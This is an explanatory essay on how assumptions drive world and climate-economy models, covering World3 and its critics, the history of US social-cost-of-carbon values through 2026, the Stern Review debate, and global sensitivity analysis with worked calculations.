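Nordhaus put the historical rate of technical progress in developed countries at 1 to 2 per cent a year, at least four times the rate the model needs. Leaving technical progress out, like leaving out the cost of bank failure, amounts to setting it at zero, and in this case that choice determines the result.

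The Sussex group's book, *Models of Doom* (1973), examined World3 sector by sector. In the pollution chapter, the group objected that World3 lumps all pollutants into a single quantity, which draws attention away from local problems that people could still solve. World3's most optimistic assumption cut pollution to a quarter of its 1970 level and allowed no further improvement. When the Sussex researchers let resource supplies and pollution control improve by a small percentage every year, they could postpone the collapse indefinitely. They summarised the original work as "Malthus in, Malthus out", after Thomas Malthus, who argued around 1800 that population tends to outrun food. In the same book, Marie Jahoda thought the most important omission was people's ability to change their social arrangements when conditions become intolerable.

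### Why doubling the resources did so little

A simple calculation shows why the modellers' own tests missed this. Suppose the world has enough of some resource to last 200 years at the present rate of use, but use grows by 4 per cent a year along with the economy. The resource then runs out in 55 years. Doubling the stock postpones exhaustion only to year 71, and multiplying it by ten postpones it only to year 110.

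If the stock stays the same but people use 1 per cent less of the resource per unit of output each year, the resource lasts 65 years, which is less than if the stock doubled. If the saving is 4.5 per cent a year, total use shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year and the resource never runs out. Exponential growth eventually uses up any one-off gain, however large, but a continuing gain may offset that growth if it is fast enough.

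Nordhaus objected to the sensitivity runs in the Limits books, which all changed the size of some quantity but never added continuing technical progress. He compared them to a conjuring trick in which "dead rabbits are pulled out of the hat" because someone had put dead bunnies in. Varying many assumptions at once, as analysts later did with the Stern Review on climate change, would not have helped either, because changing a model's parameters cannot test the effect of one that the modeller never included.

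The models also omit the feedback from prices. As a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it and look for substitutes. This slows depletion well before the stock is gone, but it prevents economic decline only if substitutes exist. Nordhaus acknowledged that a price system "can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it".

Small changes to parameters can greatly alter a model's behaviour, though. Nordhaus gives an example with only births, labour and diminishing returns, in which raising the main coefficient from 3.5 to 4.0 turns a regular cycle into fluctuations with no pattern. *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) cites a 1976 study in which Vermeulen and de Jongh found World3's results so sensitive to some parameters that the modellers must have tuned them to get the published results. The claim that collapse follows under almost any assumptions was therefore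 doubtful even for World3 as it stood.

### The modellers' reply

Forrester had invited critics to present rival models "in the same explicit detail" so that people could compare the assumptions. This is a fair defence of building such a model at all, and Nordhaus partly agreed. In an interview in *Debate sobre el crecimiento*, he credited the MIT researchers with making explicit and quantitative what people had grasped only as an impression.

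Forrester, Low and Mass (1974) replied to Nordhaus in *The debate on World dynamics*. On population, they argued that he had taken one relationship from World2, which describes what happens when everything else stays the same, and compared it with data in which several things had changed together. This kind of mistake is easy to make with a feedback model, because no single equation describes what an observer would see. But their argument applies only to the criticism about population and doesn't justify leaving technical progress out of the model.

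Meadows and colleagues replied that technology relieves symptoms without removing the underlying problem, which is growth in a finite system. They also stressed delay, because a remedy that would have worked earlier may come too late if societies notice a problem only once it is severe. Hecox thought the critics had not explained why they ignored this delay. The objection seems right, because neither Nordhaus's formula nor the calculation about resources includes a delay between scarcity and the response to it.

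In their 1992 sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, three of the original modellers added that collapse had been by far the most common outcome in thousands of runs. Supporters still use this argument. *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026) uses it to answer the objection that nobody can validate a model with thousands of parameters. The number of runs is weak evidence because all the runs share the same omission. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova made the same point about models that agree.

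### Did the critics put in optimism?

Nordhaus's conclusions depended largely on his own assumptions. He assumed that technical progress continues at a steady rate for ever, and that capital and labour can always replace natural resources, however scarce. The second assumption makes the required rate of progress much lower. If nothing can replace a resource, the stock equals 200 years of current use and population grows by 1 per cent a year, keeping living standards constant for ever requires resource-saving progress of 1.5 per cent a year. With the same stock and population growth, Nordhaus's model requires general progress of only 0.25 per cent a year.

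The critics' assumption that technical progress would continue was easier to defend than the assumption that there would be none. Progress had continued for well over a century, so modellers who set it at zero needed to explain why it would stop. But the critics also had to justify their assumption, which was still a prior belief about the next hundred years. By 1992 Nordhaus described the dispute as empirical, and said that critics would have gone too far if they had called the pessimistic scenario impossible.

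Nordhaus also described a case in which general technical progress doesn't help. Suppose that pollution rises in fixed proportion to output, nature removes it slowly, and it causes a catastrophe above some level. Output then has a ceiling, which only cleaner production can raise. Nordhaus used carbon dioxide as an example. If a doubling of its concentration were catastrophic, and nobody could reduce emissions per unit of output, the world could sustain emissions of about 7.5 billion tons of carbon a year, a quarter more than in 1992. Nordhaus did not think anyone had shown these conditions to be realistic. The example still shows that the effect of adding technology to a model depends on what the modeller assumes the technology does.

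The recommendation to stop growth also involved a policy preference, so someone could accept every equation in World3 and still prefer a different response. Meadows and colleagues acknowledged that it meant giving up some freedoms, such as having unlimited numbers of children, in exchange for others, such as relief from crowding and the threat of collapse. Some critics replied that the problem of poor countries was hunger, which an end to growth might make permanent. The 1992 book proposed a world with industrial output of $350 per person, and Nordhaus pointed out that average income was already about $4,200. Dennis Meadows answered that the $350 referred to consumer goods at 1968 prices. Nordhaus estimated that this still came to an income of only about $1,900.

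### Half a century of data

Several researchers have since compared World3's scenarios with what happened. Graham Turner found that the data most closely followed a scenario that ended in collapse. Gaya Herrington, in *Update to limits to growth*, compared newer data with four scenarios that make different assumptions about technology, resources and social change. Herrington concluded that growth would probably halt within a decade or so, but could not say whether a collapse would follow.

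*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024) adjusted the parameters of the 2005 version of World3 to fit the data better. The model still produced overshoot and collapse in the coming decade, with most peaks higher and a few years later than before. The parameters that changed most included the lifetime of industrial capital and the delay before pollution takes effect. A more recent blog post, *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, notes that the recalibrated curve implied a marked slump in the world economy by 2025, and that motor vehicle production has not followed that curve. Data from one industry can't refute a forecast of total industrial output, but the turning point is now close enough that a few more years of data should be strong evidence for or against the forecast.

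According to Nordhaus, the baseline scenario of *Beyond the Limits* had food production per head peaking in 1994 and falling by 40 per cent over the next three decades, but it has risen instead. This counts against how that version of the model represents agriculture, though it doesn't rule out a later collapse for other reasons.

Checking models against past data can rule out those that fit badly, but it can't choose between models that fit equally well, like the two models of the town's labour market. In the calculation about resources, a world with a 200-year stock and a world with a 400-year stock have the same record of use for 55 years, and then one of them runs out. Refitting the parameters, as Nebel and colleagues did, improves the dates if the structure is right but shows little about whether it is. *What is required for a post-growth model?* (2025) recommends running differently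 built models on the same scenarios, which would at least show where their predictions differ.

The separate parts of a model can be easier to test than the overall path it projects. For the 1992 version, the modellers lowered World3's curve for resource use per unit of output because actual use had fallen since 1972. They treated the fall as a single correction and kept the new curve fixed from then on, whereas a critic would have read it as part of a continuing trend. If modellers have to lower the curve again at each update, that supports the critic's reading.

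## Whose losses and which years count in the social cost of carbon

William Nordhaus, who had criticised Forrester for building a world model without estimating it from data, built his own world model, DICE, in the early 1990s. In DICE, the economy emits carbon dioxide, which warms the planet, and the warming reduces output. Governments use models of this kind to estimate the *social cost of carbon*, which is the net harm, in money, that one more metric ton of carbon dioxide does to society over all the years it affects the climate.

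A regulator multiplies the social cost of carbon by the number of tons of carbon dioxide a rule would prevent and counts the product as a benefit. A rule that prevents a million tons at a cost of $100 million fails a cost-benefit test at $51 a ton and passes at $190. The US government has used both values since 2021, and in 2020 it used values as low as $1. Most of that range comes from decisions about whose losses to count and how much weight to give the distant future.

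### From a ton of gas to a sum of money

The modeller runs the model twice, adding one ton of carbon dioxide in the second run, and compares the damage year by year. The economist Maureen Cropper divides the work into four steps in the Environmental Protection Agency's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023), a record of outside reviews of the agency's method. The modeller projects population, output and emissions, converts the emissions into changes in climate, estimates the damage, and discounts it to a present value.

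The projections run for up to three centuries, so they depend heavily on prior beliefs about growth. A richer world has more to lose but can also afford more protection. The climate step uses a few equations instead of a full climate model. The key number is how much the planet eventually warms when carbon dioxide doubles. In 2021, the UN's climate panel estimated that this was probably between 2.5 and 4 degrees Celsius.

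Many models used to estimate the social cost of carbon leave out tipping points, such as the thawing of permafrost or the collapse of an ice sheet. When Simon Dietz and colleagues added several of these in a 2021 study, their main estimate rose by about a quarter. They also found a one-in-ten chance that the tipping points would more than double the social cost of carbon.

A *damage function* converts warming into lost output. In one version of DICE, the share of output lost at T degrees of warming is 1 - 1/(1 + (T/20.46)²). The economist Martin Weitzman added a term, (T/6.081)^6.754, to the denominator so that damage would grow much faster at high temperatures.

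| Warming (°C) | Output lost, DICE curve | Output lost, Weitzman's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 4 | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 6 | 7.9% | 50% |

The curves are almost identical over the range for which there is evidence. Nobody has observed a modern economy at 6 degrees of warming, so a modeller who chooses between them relies on a prior belief about catastrophe.

Warming can also reduce either the *level* of output or its *growth*. If it lowers the level by 1 per cent, the world is 1 per cent poorer each year. If it lowers growth from 2 to 1.9 per cent a year, the world is about 9 per cent poorer after a century, and the gap keeps widening. In a 2021 paper, Richard Newell, Brian Prest and Steven Sexton tested 800 specifications on historical data. The level models that predicted best implied losses of 1 to 3 per cent of world output by 2100. Including growth effects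 widened the plausible range to between a loss of 84 per cent and a gain of 359 per cent.

Results of this kind can depend on very little data. In December 2025 *Nature* retracted a widely cited paper by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz. Critics had found that leaving out Uzbekistan, whose data were faulty, cut the paper's projected loss of output in 2100 from 62 to 23 per cent.

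To include deaths in the social cost of carbon, modellers must assign them a monetary value. Deaths make up a large part of recent estimates. Of the $185 a ton that Kevin Rennert and colleagues estimated in 2022, about $90 came from deaths due to heat and cold and $84 from farming. For its own estimates, the EPA started from an American value of about $10 million per death and scaled it in proportion to each country's income. A death in a country with a tenth of American income therefore counts as $1 million.

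Surveys and wage data can show that poorer people pay less to reduce a risk of death because they have less to spend, but this doesn't establish that a regulator should count their deaths for less. A regulator could instead give more weight to a dollar lost by a poor person. If a dollar is worth ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the income, the higher weight offsets the lower payment and every death counts equally.

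### A hundred years at 2, 3 and 7 per cent

The *discount rate* is the yearly rate at which a model reduces the value of future gains and losses. At a rate r, a loss of $1,000 in 100 years counts as a loss of $1,000/(1 + r)^100 today. That is about $138 at 2 per cent, $52 at 3 per cent and $1.15 at 7 per cent.

The discount rate matters so much because carbon dioxide does harm for centuries. Suppose a ton causes $1 of damage next year, and the yearly damage grows by 1.5 per cent a year forever, along with the economy. The present value of this hypothetical damage, in dollars, is 1/(r - 0.015), where r is the discount rate. That is about $200 at 2 per cent, $67 at 3 per cent and $18 at 7 per cent.

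Economists often build the rate from three parts:

r = δ + ηg.

Here δ is the discount applied to people's wellbeing merely because it comes later, g is the growth of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With δ at 1 per cent, η at 1 and g at 2 per cent, the rate is 3 per cent. Somebody who thinks people born later matter just as much sets δ at zero and gets 2 per cent, which raises the weight of that $1,000 from $52 to $138. Somebody who keeps δ at 1 per cent but expects growth of only 1 per cent also gets 2 per cent. A reader who sees only "2 per cent" can't tell whether it came from the first person's policy preference or the second person's prior belief about growth.

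Other economists prefer to base the discount rate on market returns. White House guidance from 2003, known as Circular A-4, recommended 3 per cent, based on what savers earned on government debt, and 7 per cent, based on the return to private capital. Supporters of a market rate argue that if other investments return 7 per cent, putting money into them instead of into cutting emissions could leave future people richer. This holds only if someone makes those investments and passes on the proceeds. Market rates also reflect the choices of people alive today, so a modeller who applies them to losses in 2150 is still deciding that those people's preferences should govern.

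Averaging present values across possible discount rates gives the low rates more influence. If 2 and 7 per cent are equally likely to be right, the expected present value of the $1,000 is about $70, the same as at a certain rate of 2.7 per cent. Almost all of that $70 comes from the 2 per cent case, because discounting at 7 per cent leaves very little. Averaging in this way is a sound way to handle uncertainty about growth, but it is less clear what it would mean to average two people's moral views about the future, since neither may accept the result.

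### The official American values

Federal agencies have used estimates of the social cost of carbon since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). By then, a federal appeals court had faulted the government for assigning no value to cuts in carbon emissions in a fuel-economy rule. In 2010, a working group set up by the Obama administration published a central value of $21 a ton. Later updates to the models the group used raised its value for a ton emitted in 2020 from about $26 to $42.

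President Trump disbanded the group in 2017. The EPA kept the group's models but counted only damage within the United States and used discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, compared the two approaches at 3 per cent and found that the value for a ton emitted that year had fallen from $50 to $7. The Biden administration went back to the Obama-era estimates, adjusted for inflation. Mondaq's *The Social Cost of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* gives the resulting interim figure as $51. The EPA then replaced these estimates in its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023).

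| Official estimate | Losses counted | Discount rate | Central value per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Global | 3% | $21 |
| 2016 | Global | 3% | $42 |
| 2017-2020 | Domestic | 3% | $7 |
| 2017-2020 | Domestic | 7% | $1 |
| 2021 | Global | 3% | $51 |
| 2023 | Global | 2% | $190 |
| Since 2025 | None in most cases | - | No official value |

The 2010 value is for a ton emitted in 2010, and the others are for a ton emitted in 2020. The 2010 and 2016 values are in 2007 dollars, and the rest are in 2018 or 2020 dollars.

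Counting only domestic losses divided the social cost of carbon by about seven, with the models and the discount rate unchanged. Raising the discount rate from 3 to 7 per cent divided it by about seven again, and neither change required any new finding about the climate.

The rise from $51 to $190 reflects both new science and a lower discount rate. Rennert and colleagues, whose model the EPA used for one of its three sets of damage estimates, got $80 at 3 per cent and $185 at 2 per cent. By those figures, new science added $29 and the lower rate added $105. But the split depends on which change comes first. New York State had already run the older federal models at 2 per cent and got $125, so changing the rate first adds $74 and the science then adds $60. The discount rate accounts for more than half of the increase either way, but there is no single correct split, because better estimates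 of distant damage matter more when the future has more weight.

The choice between global and domestic losses also depends partly on evidence. An American who cares only about Americans might still count more than $7 a ton if cuts at home persuade other countries to make cuts too. If each ton cut in the United States leads to k tons of cuts elsewhere, the domestic benefit is 7(1 + k) dollars. That is $21 if k is 2, and it reaches the global figure of $50 only if k is about 6. Other countries together emit roughly seven times as much as the United States, so nearly all of them would have to match American cuts in proportion for k to be that high. Researchers can gather evidence on how other governments respond, but no measurement can settle whether American policy should count a Bangladeshi's loss.

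### What agencies do now

In January 2025 President Trump again disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates. In May Clark (2025), the White House's acting regulatory chief, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* that the government no longer keeps a uniform estimate. Agencies must consider greenhouse gases only as far as a statute plainly requires, look only at domestic effects unless the law demands more, and avoid putting a money value on the harm even where courts require them to count the tons emitted. Clark expected the cases that need a money value to be "few to none". Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* that the memo ended the use of the $190 figure.

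The largest application came in February 2026, when the EPA repealed all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the savings at more than $1.3 trillion, about $1.1 trillion from cheaper vehicles and $200 billion from charging equipment that buyers would no longer need. It does not mention climate damage or subtract the cost of the extra fuel that drivers will buy. The full analysis counts fuel, and its results range from a net loss of $180 billion to a net gain of $920 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026). In 2024 the EPA had included climate and health benefits and calculated that the standards would bring net benefits of about $2.3 trillion.

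The choice of years also affected the fuel costs. In two of its four scenarios, the EPA counted only the first two and a half years of the fuel savings the standards would have brought, and in the other two, the savings over a vehicle's whole life. In the Federal Register (2026), it described the results as reasonable bounds.

The EPA also estimated that the repeal would add 8,300 million tons of emissions by 2055. A rough calculation shows how pricing those tons would change the EPA's most favourable result, though it ignores when the emissions occur and other differences between the estimates.

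| Value per ton | Climate cost of the repeal | Net gain in the best scenario |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $920 billion |
| $7 | $58 billion | $862 billion |
| $51 | $423 billion | $497 billion |
| $190 | $1,577 billion | -$657 billion |

The repeal's net benefit changes sign at about $111 a ton, so someone who accepts the EPA's best scenario and the 2021 value could still support the repeal on economic grounds. However, *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published by the research organisation Resources for the Future in August 2026, uses the organisation's own modelling to put the repeal's cost to Americans at more than $700 billion over about 25 years.

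The EPA said it had not relied on its economic analysis to justify the repeal, which rested on its reading of the Clean Air Act. That legal argument doesn't need a social cost of carbon. But the agency did advertise the savings, and anyone who judges them without counting climate damage is in effect setting the social cost of carbon at zero.

Clark leaves out the money value because he considers the uncertainties too great. He lists eight, including future growth, technology and the discount rate, and says monetised estimates would mislead the public. The worry about false precision is fair, but uncertainty about the size of a cost is no reason to expect it to be zero, and a range would convey the uncertainty better than leaving the value out.

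In September 2026 the EPA published a rule repealing most of its carbon standards for power plants, effective 16 November. The agency put the cost savings at $160 billion, according to GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency*. The social cost of carbon is still used outside the federal government. In October, Pope (2026), in *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?*, reported that a state governor had included it in a new energy plan.

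### Pindyck's charge

Some supporters of climate policy also distrust these models. In a 2013 article, *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?*, the MIT economist Robert Pindyck's answer was "very little", and he called the models "close to useless" for analysing policy. He argued that modellers choose inputs such as the discount rate arbitrarily, although these have huge effects on the result, and that they invent damage functions without support from theory or data. He also argued that the models provide no information about the chance of a catastrophe, which he considered the main reason to act. In 2017 he added that a modeller has enough freedom to get almost any result they want, and that the model makes the result look scientific.

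The official record partly supports him. Competent officials defended estimates of $1 and $190 within a few years of each other, and for part of that time they used the same models. The table of damage functions also supports him, since a modeller can multiply the loss at 6 degrees by six without contradicting any observation.

Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock replied to Pindyck in 2017 that a regulator has to weigh emissions somehow, and that a documented model is better than a number nobody can examine. John Weyant, who has run comparisons of such models for decades, defended them mainly as a way to understand trade-offs and interactions. All three accepted that the damage functions needed work. Metcalf and Stock's point also explains why Pindyck's criticism can't justify a carbon price of zero, and Pindyck himself supported a price on carbon.

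Part of his charge has weakened since 2013. The Climate Impact Lab, a group of American research institutions, used records from 40 countries to estimate how temperature affects deaths, and the EPA used its work in 2023. Damage functions for moderate warming are now based on much more data. The data still don't cover catastrophic warming, and modellers still have to choose δ, because no study of deaths can determine it.

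Pindyck preferred to ask experts directly about the chance of very bad outcomes and the emission cuts needed to avoid them. His 2019 survey produced an average social cost of carbon of more than $200 a ton, which fell to between $80 and $100 when he removed extreme answers and kept only the most confident respondents. His method at least presents the result as opinion, but it too leaves choices to the analyst, and the experts may have formed their opinions partly by reading the models he distrusts.

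### Averaging the models

Another way to limit one modeller's influence is to combine models built by different people. The 2010 working group gave equal weight to DICE and two other models, PAGE and FUND, and ran all three with the same discount rates and assumptions about growth and climate sensitivity. At a 3 per cent discount rate, the average social cost of carbon was about $28 in DICE, $30 in PAGE and $6 in FUND. FUND's figure was lower partly because it included benefits from warming, such as better growing conditions for some crops.

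None of the models produced the average value of $21, but using it stopped officials from choosing FUND to oppose a rule or PAGE to support one. Weighting the models equally was still a choice, since leaving FUND out would have raised the value to $29.

Averaging models reduces error less when they make the same mistakes. If n models have equally large errors with correlation ρ, the typical error of their average is √(1/n + (1 - 1/n)ρ) times that of a single model. For three models, averaging reduces the error by 42 per cent if their errors are unrelated, but by only 7 per cent if the correlation is 0.8. The three models were closer to the second case, since their builders drew on many of the same early studies of damage and left out many of the same effects.

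*The Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*, the EPA's guide to replicating its calculation, explains that in 2023 the agency again averaged three sets of damage estimates with equal weights. At a 2 per cent discount rate, all three gave results between about $190 and $200. This agreement is some reassurance about the damage step, because two of the sets came from separate teams and the third from a statistical summary of earlier studies. But all three used the same projections, climate model and discounting method, so their agreement is no evidence that those steps are right.

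Cropper called the EPA's work a "huge advance", and Resources for the Future's *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) called it the best available science. Both are well qualified to judge, but Cropper had co-chaired the committee whose recommendations the EPA followed, and researchers at Resources for the Future had led work on one of the three sets of estimates.

The most thorough comparison of model structures is a 2024 study in *PNAS* by Frances Moore and colleagues. They collected 1,823 estimates from 147 studies and recorded which features each model had, such as tipping points, effects on growth, or limits on how far goods can replace a damaged environment. The average published estimate, excluding the most extreme values, was $132 a ton. They also surveyed the studies' authors, who thought the literature as a whole underestimated the cost, largely because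 the models left things out.

Moore and colleagues then trained a statistical model to predict each estimate from the features and discount rate behind it, and used it to recalculate the published estimates as if their models had the features that experts considered appropriate. The mean rose to $283, with a 5 to 95 per cent range of $32 to $874. This shows that omissions have tended to lower the published figures. The result still depends on priors, because the weights come from the beliefs of people who chose to work on the subject. The discount rates also reflect experts' ethical views, and averaging those views does not make the result ethically neutral.

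Newer work has widened the range of estimates. In a paper first circulated in 2024, Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig related output to global temperature rather than to each country's temperature, and estimated a social cost of more than $1,000 a ton. They concluded that domestic losses alone would justify deep emissions cuts by the United States. If they are right, whether to count losses abroad matters much less for American policy. Their estimate depends on a short record of global temperatures with few large swings, so it should not yet displace the others.

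### Can a modeller leave values out?

Better data can narrow the range of estimates for damages and growth, but no measurement could establish whether a loss in Dhaka should count as much as one in Denver, or a loss in 2150 as much as one today. A poll can show what voters think, and a court can decide what the law allows, but someone can accept both findings and still think the policy is wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether the modeller must therefore take a side.

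Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgements. He reasoned that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists who accept or reject one must decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Heather Douglas extended the argument from 2000 onwards to choices made earlier in research, such as how to classify ambiguous data. She allows values to influence how much evidence is enough, but not to serve as evidence themselves. By her standard, an official could use a steep damage function because underestimating a catastrophe would be the worse mistake, but not because they want a carbon tax.

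Rudner described the risk of accepting something false. *The Epistemic Risk in Representation* (2022), by Stephanie Harvard and Eric Winsberg, adds the risk in choosing how to represent the world, a choice that can be inadequate for a purpose without being true or false. DICE represents the world as one economy, so it gives a dollar lost by a poor farmer the same weight as a dollar lost by a banker. That may be adequate for projecting average warming, but it isn't for a user who cares about poverty, and whoever built the model decided which users it would serve.

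Gregor Betz defended the opposite view, the *value-free ideal*, in 2013. It holds that moral and political judgements may influence which questions scientists study but should not influence their findings. Betz reduces his opponents' case to two premises: that scientists must accept or reject uncertain hypotheses to give useful advice, and that doing so requires value judgements. He disputes the first. A scientist who isn't sure that a ton does $190 of harm can give useful advice without accepting or rejecting that claim, by reporting a range, a probability, or a conditional statement such as "if we count global losses and discount at 2 per cent, this model gives $190".

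Rudner had anticipated part of this answer. He said that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value, so the same problem arises. Betz replies that scientists can keep weakening a claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it. The claim is then as secure as the everyday facts we all rely on without weighing the consequences of error. His last premise is that such claims can still be useful to a policymaker.

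Betz seems to be right about the discount rate and the choice between global and domestic losses, because an agency can publish a value for each combination and a minister can pick the one that matches their view. The working group partly did this by reporting values for several discount rates, though in public debate people usually cited only the central estimate.

Betz's defence is weaker for choices about what the model includes. A conditional statement can list the known omitted effects and remain true, but the minister can't learn from that list what the answer would be with those effects included. Somebody also has to decide which of the many possible conditionals to calculate. Betz could call this a choice of question, which his ideal allows. Harvard and Winsberg's objection still applies, because a minister who receives only calculations that omit tipping points or deaths abroad can't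 choose a value for what was omitted.

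## What sensitivity analysis could and could not show about the Stern Review

In October 2006 the British government published a review of the economics of climate change by Nicholas Stern, a former chief economist of the World Bank. Stern's team estimated that unchecked warming would be as bad as losing 5 to 20 per cent of the world's consumption per person, immediately and permanently, and that avoiding the worst of it would cost about 1 per cent of world output a year. Dietz, Hope and colleagues (2007), who included Stern, summarised the Review's conclusion that strong and urgent action would cost less than the damage it prevented. The Review valued the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide at about $85, four times the figure American officials adopted in 2010.

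Other economists criticized the assumptions, and Stern's team responded with a *sensitivity analysis*, a study of how a model's output changes with its assumptions. The two sides drew opposite conclusions from it.

### The Review and its critics

The estimates came from PAGE, one of the three models whose results American officials later averaged. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) breaks down the range. The 5 per cent covers losses that pass through markets. Including damage to health and the environment, which expands what the model covers, raises it to 11 per cent. Assuming that the climate responds more strongly to emissions, which changes a prior belief, raises it to 14. Giving extra weight to losses in poor countries, which applies a policy preference, brings it to about 20. Someone who accepts the first two changes but rejects the third would estimate 14 per cent.

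Most critics concentrated on the discount rate. Stern's was 1.4 per cent, far below what earlier climate-economy models had used, and Nordhaus wrote that "the Review's radical revision arises because of an extreme assumption about discounting". The economist Partha Dasgupta concluded that the call for immediate action followed more from the Stern team's views on fairness between generations than from new facts about the climate. Tol and Yohe (2006) also argued that the Review counted risk twice, and that it assumed people would remain as vulnerable to the climate as they are now for two centuries or more. They accepted that the discount rate was open to debate, but attributed these two faults to substandard analysis.

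Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of the Stern Review*, thought that uncertainty about catastrophic outcomes probably mattered most. Nobody knows the structure of the climate system well enough to rule out disasters, so the probability distribution of losses has a thick tail, meaning that extreme losses are much more likely than a bell curve would suggest. On this view, spending to slow warming is largely insurance against catastrophe.

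Stern's team published its sensitivity tests in a technical annex to a postscript, and Stern argued that they showed his result was robust. In his blog post *Sensitivity analysis* (2006), the Australian economist John Quiggin concluded from them that the crucial parameter was pure time preference, the δ in the discount-rate formula. Tol and Yohe (2007), in *A Stern Reply to the Reply to the Review of the Stern Review*, thought the team's response showed how fragile its numbers were.

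Dietz and colleagues on the Review's team replied that most people would think it unethical to disregard the future beyond the next few decades. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2007), their final rejoinder, argued that many critics misunderstood the role of formal, highly aggregated models in judging climate policy. If the models were only one part of the case, the recommendation would depend less on a fragile estimate. But the estimate would still be fragile, and newspapers and ministers repeated its figure of "5 to 20 per cent".

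### The 2010 critique

Andrea Saltelli, a specialist in sensitivity analysis at the European Commission's research centre, thought both sides had tested their models badly. In their 2010 critique, "Sensitivity analysis didn't help", he and Béatrice D'Hombres worked backwards from the Review's published results to find out how Stern's team had varied its assumptions. In *Sensitivity auditing*, a talk to Commission officials, Saltelli (2011) said they had found that the tests skipped parts of the range of possible assumptions and that the uncertainty in the percentage loss was large. Stern had acknowledged that changing the assumptions had an important effect, but Saltelli thought he should have admitted that it changed the results "a lot".

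*Climate Models as Economic Guides*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology based partly on this research, concludes more bluntly that once an analyst accounts for all the uncertainties in the Review, the estimated cost of climate damage is too uncertain to support any conclusion about how urgently to act. The essay applies the same criticism to Nordhaus, who used similar calculations to argue that most action could wait.

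A recommendation can hold across a wide range of estimates. If warming might cost anything from 4 to 40 per cent of consumption, and spending 1 per cent would prevent half of the loss, the spending is worthwhile across the whole range. The test is whether some plausible combination of assumptions reverses the advice. Nordhaus's assumptions did, since they favoured a slower start and were within the range that competent economists defended. The critique therefore counts against anyone who claimed that the calculation alone proved the case for urgency or for delay. It doesn't show that delay is safe, and the essay itself says there are strong reasons, from theory and observation, to act on climate change.

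### Changing one assumption at a time

According to Anderson, Borgonovo and colleagues (2014), in *Uncertainty in Climate Change Modeling*, both sides of the Stern dispute relied on one-at-a-time analysis. The analyst starts from a central set of assumptions, changes one, records the result and restores it before changing the next. This method is easy to explain and needs few model runs. Testing a low and a high value for each of ten inputs, plus one central run, takes 21 runs. But the method can't detect an *interaction*, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

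For example, suppose world output in 100 years is $1,000 and warming reaches 6 degrees. DICE's damage curve gives a loss of $79, and Weitzman's gives $500. The table shows what those losses are worth today at two discount rates.

| Discount rate | DICE curve | Weitzman's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.60 | $3.80 |
| 1.4% | $19.67 | $124.50 |

An analyst who starts from the DICE curve and a 5 per cent rate finds that the steeper curve adds $3.20 and the lower rate adds $19.07. Adding both to the starting value suggests a worst case of about $23, but changing both at once gives $124.50. For an analyst who starts from the steeper curve and the lower rate, the two separate changes add up to a fall of $226, which would turn the loss into a gain of $101. Catastrophic damage in the distant future matters a great deal only to someone who gives the distant future weight, so the analyst has to change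 both assumptions together to see their combined effect.

The problem grows with the number of inputs. Put each input on a scale from -1 to 1, with the central value at 0. All the possible combinations then form a square for two inputs, a cube for three, and a higher-dimensional cube for more. One-at-a-time analysis never moves further than 1 from the centre, so every run lies within a ball that just touches the cube's faces. With k inputs, the ball fills this share of the cube:

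π^(k/2) ÷ (2^k × Γ(k/2 + 1)),

where Γ is a function that extends factorials to fractions. The share is 79 per cent for two inputs, 52 per cent for three and 0.25 per cent for ten. Saltelli (2016) describes the remaining 99.75 per cent as unexplored, and compares the analyst's position to total blindness about how the model behaves when all its inputs can move.

The comparison overstates the method's coverage, since the runs lie only on a few lines through the ball. But if the inputs don't interact, the analyst can still predict every corner of the cube correctly by adding up the separate effects. The ball shows how much of the cube is left untested, and whether that matters depends on the model. Strong interactions are likely in climate-economy models, because they multiply damages by discount factors over centuries.

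The practice is nonetheless common. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2010 survey by Saltelli and Paola Annoni, who found that it was the most widely used method in the papers they reviewed from journals including *Science* and *Nature*. In a literature review, Saltelli (2019) reported that 42 per cent of highly cited papers failed to explore the possible inputs properly.

### Dividing up the uncertainty

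*Global sensitivity analysis* varies all the inputs together. The analyst gives each input a range and a probability distribution, then runs the model many times, drawing a new random value for every input each time. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the output is. The analyst then works out how much of the spread comes from each input.

The most widely used measures are based on variance, the average squared distance of the output from its mean. If Y is the output and Xi is one of the inputs, the *first-order index* is

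Var(E[Y | Xi]) ÷ Var(Y).

E[Y | Xi] is the average output when Xi has a particular value and everything else varies. The index is the share of the variance that, on average, would disappear if somebody found out the true value of Xi. The *total index* is

E[Var(Y | all inputs but Xi)] ÷ Var(Y),

which is the share that would remain, on average, if somebody found out everything except Xi. It includes the interactions in which Xi takes part. When the inputs are independent, their first-order indices add up to 1 if there are no interactions and to less than 1 if there are some.

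Suppose the two discount rates in the table are equally likely, and so are the two damage curves. The first-order index is then 0.47 for the discount rate and 0.28 for the damage curve. The remaining 0.25 comes from their interaction, which raises their total indices to 0.72 and 0.53. If research could settle the discount rate, a government that could fund research on only one of the two would reduce the variance more by choosing the discount rate.

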